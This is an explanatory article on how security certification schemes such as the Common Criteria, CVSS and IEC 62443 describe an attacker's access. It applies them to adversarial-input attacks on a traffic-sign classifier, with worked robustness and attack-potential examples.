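# Attacker access assumptions in certifying the robustness of machine-learning components

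## Security certificates, adversarial inputs and the attacker's access

A security certificate is a recognised body's statement that a product was evaluated and met a scheme's requirements. Buyers rely on certificates when choosing smart cards, firewalls or operating systems because few can check the security of these products themselves. Each certificate covers only attackers who have a certain level of access to the product and knowledge about it, and who can put in a limited amount of effort. A product that withstands attacks over the internet may fail quickly against an attacker who has physical access to it.

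Some of these products contain a machine-learning model, a component that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Small, deliberate changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, can make such a model give a wrong answer. Researchers measure how well a model withstands these changes, but the figure they report, like a certificate, holds only for a stated attacker. Security evaluators describe that attacker as a remote user, a thief or a dishonest administrator, while machine-learning researchers ask whether the attacker knows the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Before a robustness figure can support a certificate, somebody has to work out whether both refer to the same attacker.

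### What a certificate covers

Many evaluations follow the Common Criteria (2022), a standard to which government agencies from twelve countries contributed. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408. The newest edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026 with revised terminology and corrections. It keeps the caution that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties evaluated and the methods used.

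The standard leaves issuing certificates to separate schemes. Under the European Union's EUCC scheme, an accredited laboratory evaluates the product and a certification body then issues the certificate, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EUCC certificates have been available since February 2025, at two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The European Commission's *cybersecurity certification framework* provides for their recognition in every member state. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the first two. One was for a smart card for vehicle tachographs, according to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, the card's manufacturer.

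The target of evaluation is the product or part of a product that a certificate covers, with its boundary and configuration. It need not match what the customer buys. For example, it can be a database application without its usual remote client, or a cryptographic co-processor without the rest of its chip. The Common Criteria permit this as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Many catalogues of certified products list the commercial product without stating how much of it the laboratory examined.

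Suppose a company trains a classifier that names the traffic sign in a picture, and sells it to three buyers. One runs it behind a paid web service, where customers upload photographs and get labels back. A carmaker builds it into the camera unit of a car. A publisher puts the weights online for anyone to download. All three have the same model, but the natural target of evaluation differs: the web service with its log-in and usage limits, the camera unit as a sealed device, or the file of weights alone.

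The security target is the document that sets out the assets to protect, the threats to them and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. A threat is an adverse action that an agent performs on an asset, and the description of the agent can include expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One example in the Common Criteria is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who copies confidential files over a network.

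Assumptions differ from threats in that the laboratory takes them as true and does not test them. The security target might assume, for example, that administrators' consoles stand in a restricted area, or that the product never connects to an untrusted network. Because assumptions are not tested, the Common Criteria allow them only about the product's environment, never about the product's own behaviour.

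This rule matters a lot for a model whose weights are supposed to stay secret. The web service could plausibly assume that its hosting company keeps the weights confidential, if the hosting company lies outside the target. The carmaker cannot make a similar assumption when the target is the camera unit, because the weights are inside it. The unit itself must then keep them secret, and the laboratory has to examine that secrecy if the certificate is to rely on it. For the publisher, the assumption that the weights are secret would be plainly false. The laboratory also evaluates the security target itself, which should help expose such unrealistic assumptions.

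Under the Common Criteria, a buyer can rely on a certificate's assurance only if the threats in the security target match the buyer's own, the buyer's operating environment meets the stated requirements, and the buyer follows the developer's guidance on installation and use. The buyer has to check that these conditions hold.

### Adversarial inputs and robust accuracy

An adversarial input, usually called an "adversarial example" in the literature, is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The terms for attacker knowledge used below also come from this taxonomy. It describes an attack in which Eykholt and colleagues put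 black and white stickers on road signs and evaded a sign classifier in various physical settings.

Whether a model resists adversarial inputs depends on which changes count. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, and the model's new answer would be correct. Researchers therefore define a perturbation set, which contains the input changes an attacker is allowed to make. For example, the set may allow each pixel to shift by at most a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted attack.

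A very small model shows how this works. Reduce the sign classifier to one question, stop sign or not, and let it use only three features of the picture:

score = 0.5 × (feature 1) − 0.4 × (feature 2) + 0.3 × (feature 3)

A score above zero means "stop sign". A photograph of a stop sign has the features 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, so it scores 0.20 − 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.10, and the answer is right.

If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.1, the most damaging choice is to lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one, each by the full 0.1. The features become 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The score falls by 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.12, from 0.10 to −0.02, so the model no longer detects the stop sign.

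The same sum also gives a guarantee. If each feature can move by at most some amount *e*, the score can move by at most (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) × *e*, or 1.2*e*. *e* must reach 0.10 / 1.2, or about 0.083, to use up the margin of 0.10. Smaller shifts cannot change this photograph's classification, whoever chooses them.

Robust accuracy follows from the margins. Suppose the model classifies eight of ten test photographs correctly, but two of those eight score within 0.12 of zero. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its robust accuracy against shifts of 0.1 is 60%. A different permitted shift could change the robust accuracy of the same model.

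### What knowledge buys the attacker

An attacker who has the weights can tell from their signs which way to change each input, without searching. The signs are plus, minus and plus, so the attacker lowers the first input, raises the second and lowers the third.

An attacker who can only submit inputs and see scores needs four queries to recover the three weights. The unaltered photograph scores 0.10, and raising one feature at a time by 0.1 gives scores of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.13. Dividing the differences of +0.05, −0.04 and +0.03 by 0.1 gives the weights exactly. The fifth submission can then be the same attack that the better-informed attacker would have used.

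If the model returns only labels, the attacker can still try every combination of raising and lowering the inputs by 0.1. Only one of the eight combinations flips the answer, so the attacker needs at most eight attempts. A single blind guess has a one-in-eight chance of success. Trying every combination is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, but attackers have better methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

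An attacker's knowledge of a model affects how hard it is to find a failure, but the failure exists either way. The model would give the wrong answer for the input 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 even if nobody had ever queried it. A web service that blocked each customer after three queries would make that input harder to find, and this may be a good security measure. But the limit is part of the service, so it no longer applies when the model is installed in a car.

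### Two meanings of "certified"

A theorem shows that shifts below 0.083 can never change the photograph's classification, so machine-learning papers would call the classification "certified" within that range. Vassilev and colleagues use the word in the same sense when they list "certified techniques" among the defences against adversarial inputs. One such technique is randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction when random noise disturbs the input.

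No laboratory or certification body is involved in this. A supplier could truthfully advertise the sign classifier as "certifiably robust" even if nobody outside the company had examined it, and a purchasing department could easily mistake that claim for something like an EUCC certificate. The department could also wrongly assume that a product with such a certificate is certifiably robust, when a product can hold one without any theorem about its inputs.

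From here on, "security certificate" means only the statement by a recognised body. "Robustness proof" means a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated set alters a model's output, even where the literature calls this "certified robustness".

### The parts of an access assumption

A full threat model specifies the attacker's goal and the access assumption, which consists of the attacker's reach, knowledge, permitted input changes and effort. Stating only that the attacker has "black-box access" leaves most of this unspecified.

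Reach describes whether the attacker is remote, logged in as a user, in physical possession of the device, or inside the organisation. Security evaluators tend to consider reach first. The NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for it. The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities, including control over training data and control over source code, and the closest to reach is query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions.

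Machine-learning research has worked out the attacker's knowledge in the most detail. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) splits it into five items: the training data, how the system turns real objects into features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and feedback from the deployed classifier. Vassilev and colleagues use three broader classes. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks assume the ability to query it but little or no knowledge of it, and gray-box attacks fall in between.

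Their general definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data. An attacker doesn't need that data to attack a finished model, as the three-feature example shows, and Biggio and colleagues leave it out of their own "perfect knowledge" scenario for evasion. So a white-box attacker here is one who knows the model's architecture, weights and defences.

One fair objection is that few real attackers know that much. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and call black-box attacks the most practical kind, but they defend white-box testing as a way to see how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. Biggio and colleagues warn that security based on the attacker's ignorance depends on a secret that may be impractical to keep. They accept such secrets only if they are well justified. For a certified product, the security target would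 have to include that justification, either as an assumption about the environment or as something the product itself must achieve.

The perturbation set is the set of permitted input changes. The general model of the Common Criteria has no obvious counterpart to it, and the convenient sets that researchers use may not match what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing tiny optimal changes.

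An attacker's effort covers time, skill, equipment and the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker can submit before being stopped or giving up. The Common Criteria express the effort an attack requires as a score called attack potential.

For the sign classifier, the four parts come out roughly as follows.

| | Web service | Car camera unit | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
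| Reach | Remote, logged in as a paying customer | A passer-by who can touch the sign, or an owner who holds the unit | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Knowledge | Black-box: labels, perhaps scores | Black-box or less for the passer-by; possibly white-box for an owner who extracts the weights | White-box |
| Permitted input changes | Any pixel of the uploaded file | For the passer-by, whatever still works on a physical sign, such as stickers | Depends on where somebody puts the model to use |
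| Effort | Limited by price and query budget | Time at the roadside, or tools to open the unit | As many trials as the attacker's own computer allows |

What an attacker can reach and what they know about the model vary independently. The passer-by with the stickers never touches the car's electronics but could still know every weight in the model, because the publisher has put the weights online. The same is true of the web service's customers. The "black-box" entries in the table are correct only as long as nobody realizes that the three products use the same model.

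### What the evaluator gets to see

Evaluator access is the access a testing laboratory has to a product, and it is separate from the attacker's access. Under the Common Criteria, the laboratory receives the product and its security target, and usually design documents and the developer's test results. Some requirements also call for source code. The laboratory may therefore hold the sign classifier's weights even though the security target describes an attacker who can only upload photographs. The term "white-box" refers to the laboratory's access in "white-box test" and to the attacker's access in "white-box attacker".

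Extra access saves the laboratory work. With the weights, it can find the failing photograph directly and then estimate what a paying customer would need to find the same one. If that is too much for any attacker in the intended environment, the Common Criteria call the failure a residual vulnerability, a weakness that nobody can exploit in that environment but that an attacker with greater attack potential than expected there could use. A product can pass its evaluation with such failures, and a buyer who expects stronger attackers would want to know about them.

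Testing with too little access is the more serious problem. If a laboratory tests the publisher's model only through a web interface and finds no failure in 1,000 queries, that result is poor evidence that the model would withstand the stronger attackers it will face, because anyone who downloads the file can compute the damaging direction from the weights.

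## How certification schemes state remote, authenticated and insider access

A laboratory uses a description of the attacker that others have written, and the wording varies by scheme. Five frameworks could plausibly apply to a product like the sign classifier: the Common Criteria, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems, ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles, and the EU Cybersecurity Act.

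Three of these lead to security certificates for products. Schemes such as EUCC apply the Common Criteria, and the EU sets up EUCC and similar schemes under the Cybersecurity Act. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, an industry consortium, runs ISASecure CSA, a programme that certifies components to IEC 62443. CVSS only rates the severity of known weaknesses, and ISO/SAE 21434 includes methods for rating the feasibility of attacks on a vehicle. These ratings can help a manufacturer decide what to fix first, but they are not security certificates.

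### Threats, assumptions and trusted administrators

The Common Criteria have no field for the attacker's position. Whoever writes the security target states it in free text, either by describing a threat or by making an assumption that removes one. The Common Criteria's examples of threats include an eavesdropper on the internet and a system administrator who violates users' privacy, so the writer can name an insider as the attacker. If the writer assumes that only administrative staff can get near the product, the laboratory does not test for physical tampering by visitors.

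The standard does not cover how the author arrives at the list of threats, so a buyer worried about dishonest employees has to check whether the list includes them. The definitions and examples here come from the 2022 text. The 2026 ISO/IEC edition still has separate clauses for threats and assumptions.

The Common Criteria define an administrator as an entity trusted to some degree with respect to all the policies that the product's security functions enforce. A note adds that security targets typically assume administrators follow these policies at all times, though the degree of trust varies. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects a cross-reference in that note without changing its meaning.

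For the web service, the usual approach would treat the paying customer as a threat and the operator's administrators as trusted. If one of those administrators copied the weights onto a USB stick, the operator would have broken an assumption on which the certificate depended, but the product would not have failed its evaluation.

A bought-in model can also fall outside the evaluation. If the evidence needed to evaluate a third party's component is unavailable, the Common Criteria place the component in the operating environment, and the security target must state as an objective that it works as intended. Suppose the carmaker buys the classifier from a supplier who refuses to hand over design documents. The camera unit could still get a certificate, but the certificate would cover the electronics around the model and assume that the model works as intended. The carmaker's duty to keep the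 weights secret, described earlier, applies only while the model is inside the target of evaluation.

### Distance and privileges in CVSS

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) has the most explicit vocabulary for reach. FIRST is a US-based non-profit that helps security response teams, and version 4.0 of its system gives a weakness a severity score from 0 to 10. One of the inputs, the attack vector, has four values:

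- Network: the attack works across one or more routers, possibly from anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the attacker must share a local network, a restricted administrative network or a short radio range, such as Bluetooth.
- Local: the attacker works at the keyboard or through a remote terminal, or gets a legitimate user to open a malicious file.
- Physical: the attacker has to touch or manipulate the device.

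The score rises with distance. FIRST reasons that more people could attack a product across a network than could get their hands on it.

A separate CVSS metric, privileges required, records what the attacker must already be allowed to do. "None" means no log-in, "low" means an ordinary user's rights, and "high" means significant control, such as an administrator's. How the attacker obtained these rights does not affect the score. CVSS therefore has no value that means "insider", and a dishonest administrator and a thief with the administrator's password get the same score.

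Authenticated access can also be hard to classify. According to FIRST, an account that people can open for themselves generally does not count as a required privilege if the attacker can obtain it as part of the attack. The web service's customers log in, but if anyone with an email address can sign up, an analyst would probably enter "none" for required privileges.

CVSS does not score how much the attacker knows, which is what machine-learning researchers care about most. Analysts assume that the attacker knows the weakness perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the system, including default defences such as rate limits. A white-box attacker and a black-box attacker would therefore get the same score for the same image that makes the model fail. Secret weights might still affect the score, because attack complexity counts as high when the attacker must first obtain a secret specific to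 the target, such as a cryptographic key. But this applies only if the attacker must repeat that work for every target. Weights shared by every camera unit would not qualify, because extracting them from one unit is enough for all of them.

FIRST also excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. If an attacker needs 900 queries to find a picture that makes the component fail, and the picture then works every time, the complexity is still low. This suits CVSS, whose users want to know how bad a weakness is once somebody has found it. But for a robustness claim that depends on a query budget, finding the weakness is most of the attacker's work.

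The stickers on the road sign fit none of the four attack vectors well. The passer-by touches the sign but not the camera unit, which is the vulnerable system, so "physical" is wrong on a strict reading. No network is involved. An analyst might choose "local" because a driver who brings the camera to the malicious sign is like a user who opens a malicious file, but another analyst could reasonably disagree.

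### Levels that grade skill and resources

IEC 62443 grades attackers by their means, skills, resources and motivation. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA, the standards began in the process industries and have since spread to building automation, medical devices and transportation. In ISAGCA's summary of the four security levels, level 1 protects against casual or coincidental violations. Level 2 protects against intentional attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems. Level 4 assumes extended resources and high motivation.

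None of these definitions specifies where the attacker is, so a level 2 attacker could be on another continent or on the factory floor. The detailed requirements do address the attacker's position. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) reviews them individually. There are 50 requirements at level 1, 93 at level 2, 116 at level 3 and 122 at level 4. At level 1, everybody with the same role may share one account. Level 2 requires a component to distinguish individual users, which makes an insider's actions easier to trace. The component must also let the plant adapt roles so that staff have no more access than they need.

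Level 2 also requires protection for the diagnostic and test ports that manufacturers leave in their devices. Using such a port usually requires physical access, but ISASecure points out that an attacker could get this anywhere in the supply chain between the factory and the installation. On a camera unit, a test port may be the easiest way to read out the model's weights.

A level can describe what a component is capable of, what a plant's owner wants for part of the plant, or what the finished installation achieves. The owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with shared security needs, and sets a target level for each. A component's certificate covers only its capability.

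The level on the certificate therefore needs checking, because a genuine certificate may not cover any deliberate attacker. ISASecure states in its paper that level 1 capabilities do not address intentional attacks. The paper argues for a higher minimum, which gives ISASecure a reason to make level 1 look weak, but ISAGCA's wording of the level supports the statement. ISASecure nevertheless lists an ABB industrial controller as certified at level 1 in November 2025.

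The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels, none of which specifies whether the attacker is remote, authenticated or an insider. The "basic" level addresses known basic risks, "substantial" adds attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. At the basic level, a review of technical documents can be enough, and a scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products. The substantial level requires a check for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests of the security functions. The high level adds penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break in.

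Under EUCC, the Common Criteria security target still defines the attacker's access. A product certified as "high" may have withstood very skilled attackers and still depend on a locked server room. Because the certified level indicates only how capable the attacker was, buyers can find the assumed access in the security target.

### Three ways to rate an attack on a car

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers how carmakers and their suppliers manage cybersecurity risk over a vehicle's life. Auditors can certify a company's processes against it, but the company itself rates the risk of each attack. To do this, an analyst traces a path an attacker could follow, rates its feasibility as high, medium, low or very low, and combines that rating with the harm the attack would do.

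The standard suggests three methods for rating feasibility. The simplest uses only the attack vector, with suggested ratings of "high" for network, "medium" for adjacent, "low" for local and "very low" for physical attacks. Another uses the exploitability part of CVSS, which also covers privileges, complexity and whether a user must act. The third uses attack potential, which is based on time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment.

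The choice of method could change the result a lot for the camera unit. If an owner opens the unit to read out the weights, this is a physical attack with very low feasibility by attack vector alone. The attack-potential method could give a higher rating because it also takes into account that the owner has unlimited time with the unit. If somebody then puts the extracted weights online, preparing stickers becomes much easier. The attack-potential rating can reflect this because the knowledge is now public, while the attack-vector rating stays the same.

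A very low rating for physical attacks seems reasonable when each attack affects one car. It is much less convincing when many cars share a model, because an attacker can take one unit apart and use what they learn against every other car.

### The wording side by side

The table shows where the attacker's position goes in each framework, and then how the three buyers' attackers would fit in. "No place" means the analyst has nowhere in the framework to record the item.

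| | Common Criteria | CVSS 4.0 | IEC 62443 | ISO/SAE 21434 | EU Cybersecurity Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | A threat, unless an assumption removes it | Attack vector: network or adjacent | Not in the levels; rules on zones and remote sessions | Vector method: high or medium | Not in the levels |
| Authenticated | A threat from an authorised user | Privileges required: low | Individual identification from level 2 | Only in the CVSS-based method | Not in the levels |
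| Physical | A threat, unless an assumption removes it | Attack vector: physical | Protected test ports from level 2 | Vector method: very low | Not in the levels |
| Insider | Can be a threat, but administrators are usually trusted | No value of its own; nearest is privileges required: high | Adaptable roles from level 2 | No category of its own | Not in the levels |
| Model knowledge | Only as part of attack potential | No place; full knowledge assumed | No place | Only in the attack-potential method | No place |
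| Query budget | Only indirectly, as part of attack potential | No place; attempts do not count | No place | Only indirectly, in the attack-potential method | No place |
| Web service | Customers are a threat; the operator's administrators are trusted | Network; privileges none with open sign-up, otherwise low | Outside its usual field | Outside its field | An online service; level depends on attackers' skills |
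| Car camera unit | An owner who opens the unit is a threat | Physical for the owner; no good fit for stickers | Level 2 would protect the test port | Very low for the owner by vector; possibly higher by attack potential | A product; level depends on attackers' skills |
| Published weights | Anyone with the file is a threat | Depends on the product that runs the model | A bare file is not one of the component types | Model knowledge counts as public | Same wording, though everyone has the weights |

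CVSS, the IEC 62443 levels and the Cybersecurity Act levels do not distinguish white-box from black-box attackers, and they have no place to record a supplier's report that a model "withstood 1,000 black-box queries". Of the five, only the Common Criteria and one of the vehicle methods could take that result into account. Both do so through attack potential, and the next section explains how it is scored.

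### When a certified component moves into a larger product

An attacker's position can change when someone builds a component into a larger system, even if the component itself stays the same. The Common Criteria describe three arrangements. In a layered product, one component runs on top of another and uses its functions, as a smart card's software runs on its chip. In a networked arrangement, two components communicate over a defined channel, and integrators should consider that assumptions about either one may no longer hold. An embedded component sits inside a larger one, usually with no separation, so other parts may bypass or modify its security functions.

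Only the layered arrangement has its own evaluation techniques. One technique combines two products that have each been evaluated, but it only covers attack potential up to "enhanced-basic", well below the top of the scale. The other, composite evaluation, has no such limit and is common for smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the chip, a card manufacturer adds the software, and a further evaluation covers the software and how it uses the chip. Common Criteria's handbook for evaluators, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), has separate sections for checking such a product's security target, design and integration.

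Composite evaluation depends on information passing from one laboratory to the next. The full report on the chip usually contains trade secrets, so the chip's evaluator writes a shorter one. It describes which attack paths the laboratory considered, what it tested and how well the defences worked. It also covers residual vulnerabilities related to advice on integrating the chip. The company that assembles the product must then show that it followed this advice, or justify why the product is secure anyway. The composite evaluator then examines whether the combination has any exploitable vulnerability.

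Each residual vulnerability was harmless for a reason, and the evaluator has to find out whether that reason still holds. Suppose a laboratory evaluates the sign classifier as a software and hardware module for the web service. The security target assumes that attackers can only reach it over the network and that the module stands in a locked server room. The laboratory finds two weaknesses:

- A test port on the module gives access to the weights. Nobody outside the server room can reach the port.
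- A customer could find a failing picture with about 800 queries. The service cuts each customer off after 100.

The laboratory reasonably treats both as residual vulnerabilities, and the module gets its certificate. The carmaker then builds the module into the camera unit without changing its code, and both weaknesses become exploitable. An owner can put the unit on a workbench, connect a cable to the port and copy the weights. The owner can also hold 800 pictures in front of the lens, because the query limit was part of the web service, not the module.

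An owner who finds a change that fools the model on the workbench can try to turn it into stickers, which may work against other cars without any access to them. The stickers may fail when distance and light change, but the car's evaluator could hardly dismiss the attack on the ground that the module is "remote-only".

In a composite evaluation, the carmaker would have to explain how it followed the advice to keep the module in a locked room, which is impossible in a car. It could instead disable the port and encrypt the weights. It would also need a new argument about the failing pictures, because a limit on queries makes little sense for a camera that has to look at every sign it passes. A carmaker that only cited the module's certificate would skip these steps.

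Several other Common Criteria rules limit which of the module's evaluation results the carmaker can reuse. The new layer cannot rely on functions that lay outside the module's original target of evaluation. A certificate that covered the log-in and the protection of customer data, but not the model's answers to altered pictures, would contribute no evidence about those answers. The standard also covers only cases where the module's assurance level is at least as high as the one sought for the whole product. The layered approach assumes that the layer above does not change the module, so a carmaker that retrained the model on its own pictures could not reuse the old results as they stand.

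If the carmaker instead compiled the classifier into the camera's software as a library, this would be an embedded arrangement, and the standard has no special technique for those. The straightforward solution is to evaluate the whole camera unit as one product and include the car owner among the attackers from the start.

### Is it reasonable to leave insiders out?

The Common Criteria treats administrators as trusted partly because of its scope. The standard covers the security functions of products and excludes organisational, personnel and procedural measures not directly related to those functions, although it states that such measures can provide significant security. A laboratory evaluating a camera unit cannot examine the honesty of the people a future buyer will employ. ISO/IEC keeps this exclusion in the 2026 edition.

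Another argument, a practical one, is that somebody has to install updates and change settings, and a product can do little against a person authorized to switch off its protections. An administrator who can replace the sign classifier with a different model does not need adversarial inputs, so robust accuracy would be irrelevant to that attack.

The industrial standards differ because they cover more than products. ISAGCA explains that an industrial control system, as IEC 62443 defines it, includes the people and procedures that run it, and that the threat actors include careless and malicious insiders. The standard's remedies are fairly modest, such as individual accounts and narrower roles. They help limit and trace what an employee does, but they are not meant to secure a device against its own administrator. FIRST includes insiders in CVSS, but a weakness scores lower if the attacker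 needs privileges to exploit it.

Trusting administrators is reasonable for most of what they do to a product, but it is harder to justify when the model's weights are secret. A colleague can undo a setting that a dishonest administrator changed, and the damage is limited to one place. But if the administrator copies the weights, every outsider who receives the copy becomes a white-box attacker, and the owner cannot recall the file. Replacing the model may not fully help if the new one makes similar mistakes.

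The group of people who must be trusted is also larger than the word "administrator" suggests. Engineers who trained the model may have copies, as may the hosting company and repair staff. A security target's assumption that administrators are trustworthy does not necessarily cover these other groups. Deliberate tampering during development is a separate problem, which a later section discusses.

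Certification schemes should treat an insider's actions separately from an insider's knowledge. A security target can include the assumption that administrators will not sabotage the product, because few products could pass without it. Assuming that nobody will ever leak the weights calls for much more caution, particularly when many people hold them and the product will stay in use for years. The laboratory can test the model as if the attacker had the weights, even when the security target includes the assumption that everyone with access to them is trustworthy. If the model passes, the certificate does not depend on those people keeping the weights secret, and a failure at least shows the buyer how much depends on their secrecy.

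## Scoring an attack on a model under the Common Criteria

Annex B of the evaluators' handbook, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), explains how to score attack potential, the effort an attack takes. An evaluator gives the attack points for five factors, adds them up and compares the total with the level of resistance the developer has claimed, and a few judgement calls can decide whether a model passes.

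### The five factors

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month and 7 for up to two; then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to three, four, five and six months, and 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
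| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes, from noticing that a weakness may exist to carrying out the attack. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks.

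The points for knowledge depend on how closely the developer guards the information. The developer shares restricted information with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. A model's weights could belong in any of these categories, or be public. The scale counts white-box knowledge as part of the attack's difficulty, worth up to 11 points, rather than treating white-box and black-box attackers as separate kinds.

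The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product the attack requires. Access is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult if it needs more. Unlimited access means the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough samples. "None" applies to attacks that cannot finish in time, such as one that takes two weeks to find a key that changes every week.

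Standard equipment includes ordinary computers and simple attack scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment, such as hundreds of linked PCs or a more extensive attack program, takes some money or programming. Bespoke equipment is very expensive, custom-made or subject to controls on who may have it.

The handbook describes motivation as part of attack potential but assigns it no points. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides which attackers the product should resist.

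### From points to a level

The AVA_VAN levels are the Common Criteria's five levels of vulnerability analysis. Each fixes the attack potential that a product must withstand. A successful attack rules out some levels, depending on its score:

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
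| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

Levels 1 and 2 have the same threshold but differ in how thoroughly the evaluator looks for weaknesses. At level 1, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses. Level 2 adds an unstructured analysis of the product's documents. Level 3 adds a closer look at the parts that cause concern, and levels 4 and 5 add a planned examination of all the design evidence.

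The public search also changes with the level, and the handbook expects evaluators to cover conference papers and university theses only from level 3. This could matter a lot for the sign classifier, because researchers usually publish new attacks on models in those places, and the laboratory might have tried none of these attacks for a level 2 certificate.

The fourth edition of the handbook, ISO/IEC 18045, came out in May 2026. Its foreword lists the main changes as revised terminology, revised work units for evaluators and alignment with the rest of the standard. It does not mention attack potential, so the points and bands are probably the same, but a laboratory using the new edition should check Annex B. According to the Common Criteria portal, laboratories using the 2022 handbook must also apply the latest errata.

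### Four attacks on the sign classifier

The scores below are illustrative, not evaluation results. They assume that the security target promises correct labels for slightly altered pictures, that the target of evaluation is the web service, and that every attack works. The last row rescores the attack that uses the model's weights, for the case where someone has already published them.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Highest level still possible |
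|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | None |
| Unrestricted queries over two weeks | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | None |
| Queries slowed by a rate limit | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Closely held weights | 0 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| The same weights, now public | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | None |

In the transfer attack, the attacker downloads another sign classifier to use as a surrogate for the model behind the web service. The attacker alters pictures until the surrogate misclassifies them, then submits them to the service. The attack needs about a week and a proficient attacker, but almost no access to the service. Even if the evaluator counted the computers as specialised equipment, the total score would be only 8.

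In the unrestricted query attack, the attacker sends the service 800 pictures and needs two weeks, including the programming. This is less than a month of access, so the opportunity is moderate. An evaluator who thought nobody would notice the queries could call the access unlimited and score the attack 5 instead of 9, but the service fails every level with either score.

If the operator limits each customer to 20 queries a day, the same 800 queries take 40 days. With two weeks of preparation, the attack takes just under two months. Elapsed time rises to 7 points and opportunity to 10, so the rate limit alone raises the total from 9 to 20.

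The total drops from 20 points to 10 if customers can query for weeks with no risk of detection, because that arguably counts as unlimited access. The service could then pass only level 2. The attacker might also get around the query limit by opening ten accounts and finishing in four days. So the operator would need to detect suspicious querying and limit queries per person rather than per account.

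A worked example in the handbook shows how little a weak limit achieves. A terminal accepts four-digit pass numbers and locks after repeated failures, which still allows an attacker 60 guesses an hour. With 5,026 possible numbers, the average attack needs 2,513 guesses and takes about 42 hours. The attack scores one point. (The handbook calls this "below" Basic, although its table of bands starts at 0. The product fails in either case.) At 60 queries an hour, the 800 pictures would take less than 14 hours.

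An expert with the weights can compute the damaging change in less than a day. Most of this attack's 18 points come from the assumption that only a few people have the weights. The expert rating may also be too high, because public tools can do this computation. Rating the attacker as proficient instead would lower the total to 15, or to 4 once the weights are public.

Suppliers often start from a public model and train it further on their own data. When a developer has altered a publicly available design, the handbook advises evaluators to give between 0 and 3 points for knowledge, depending on how much the changes matter. By the same reasoning, weights that differ only slightly from those of a public model should not receive 11 points just because the supplier tightly restricts access to them.

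### The cheapest attack decides

The evaluator scores each successful attack separately. Under the Common Criteria, the product fails if even one successful attack scores below the threshold. The sign classifier therefore fails every level as long as the transfer attack works, however strictly the operator limits queries or guards the weights.

If the supplier retrains the model and the transfer attack stops working, the unrestricted query attack has the lowest score, 9 points, and the service still fails. Adding the rate limit and proper monitoring raises that attack's score to 20. The lowest score is then 18, for the attack that uses the weights, so the service can pass level 3. A stricter rate limit would not get the service to level 4, because the attack that uses the weights does not depend on queries. If the weights leak after certification, the lowest score drops to 7, even though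 the product has not changed.

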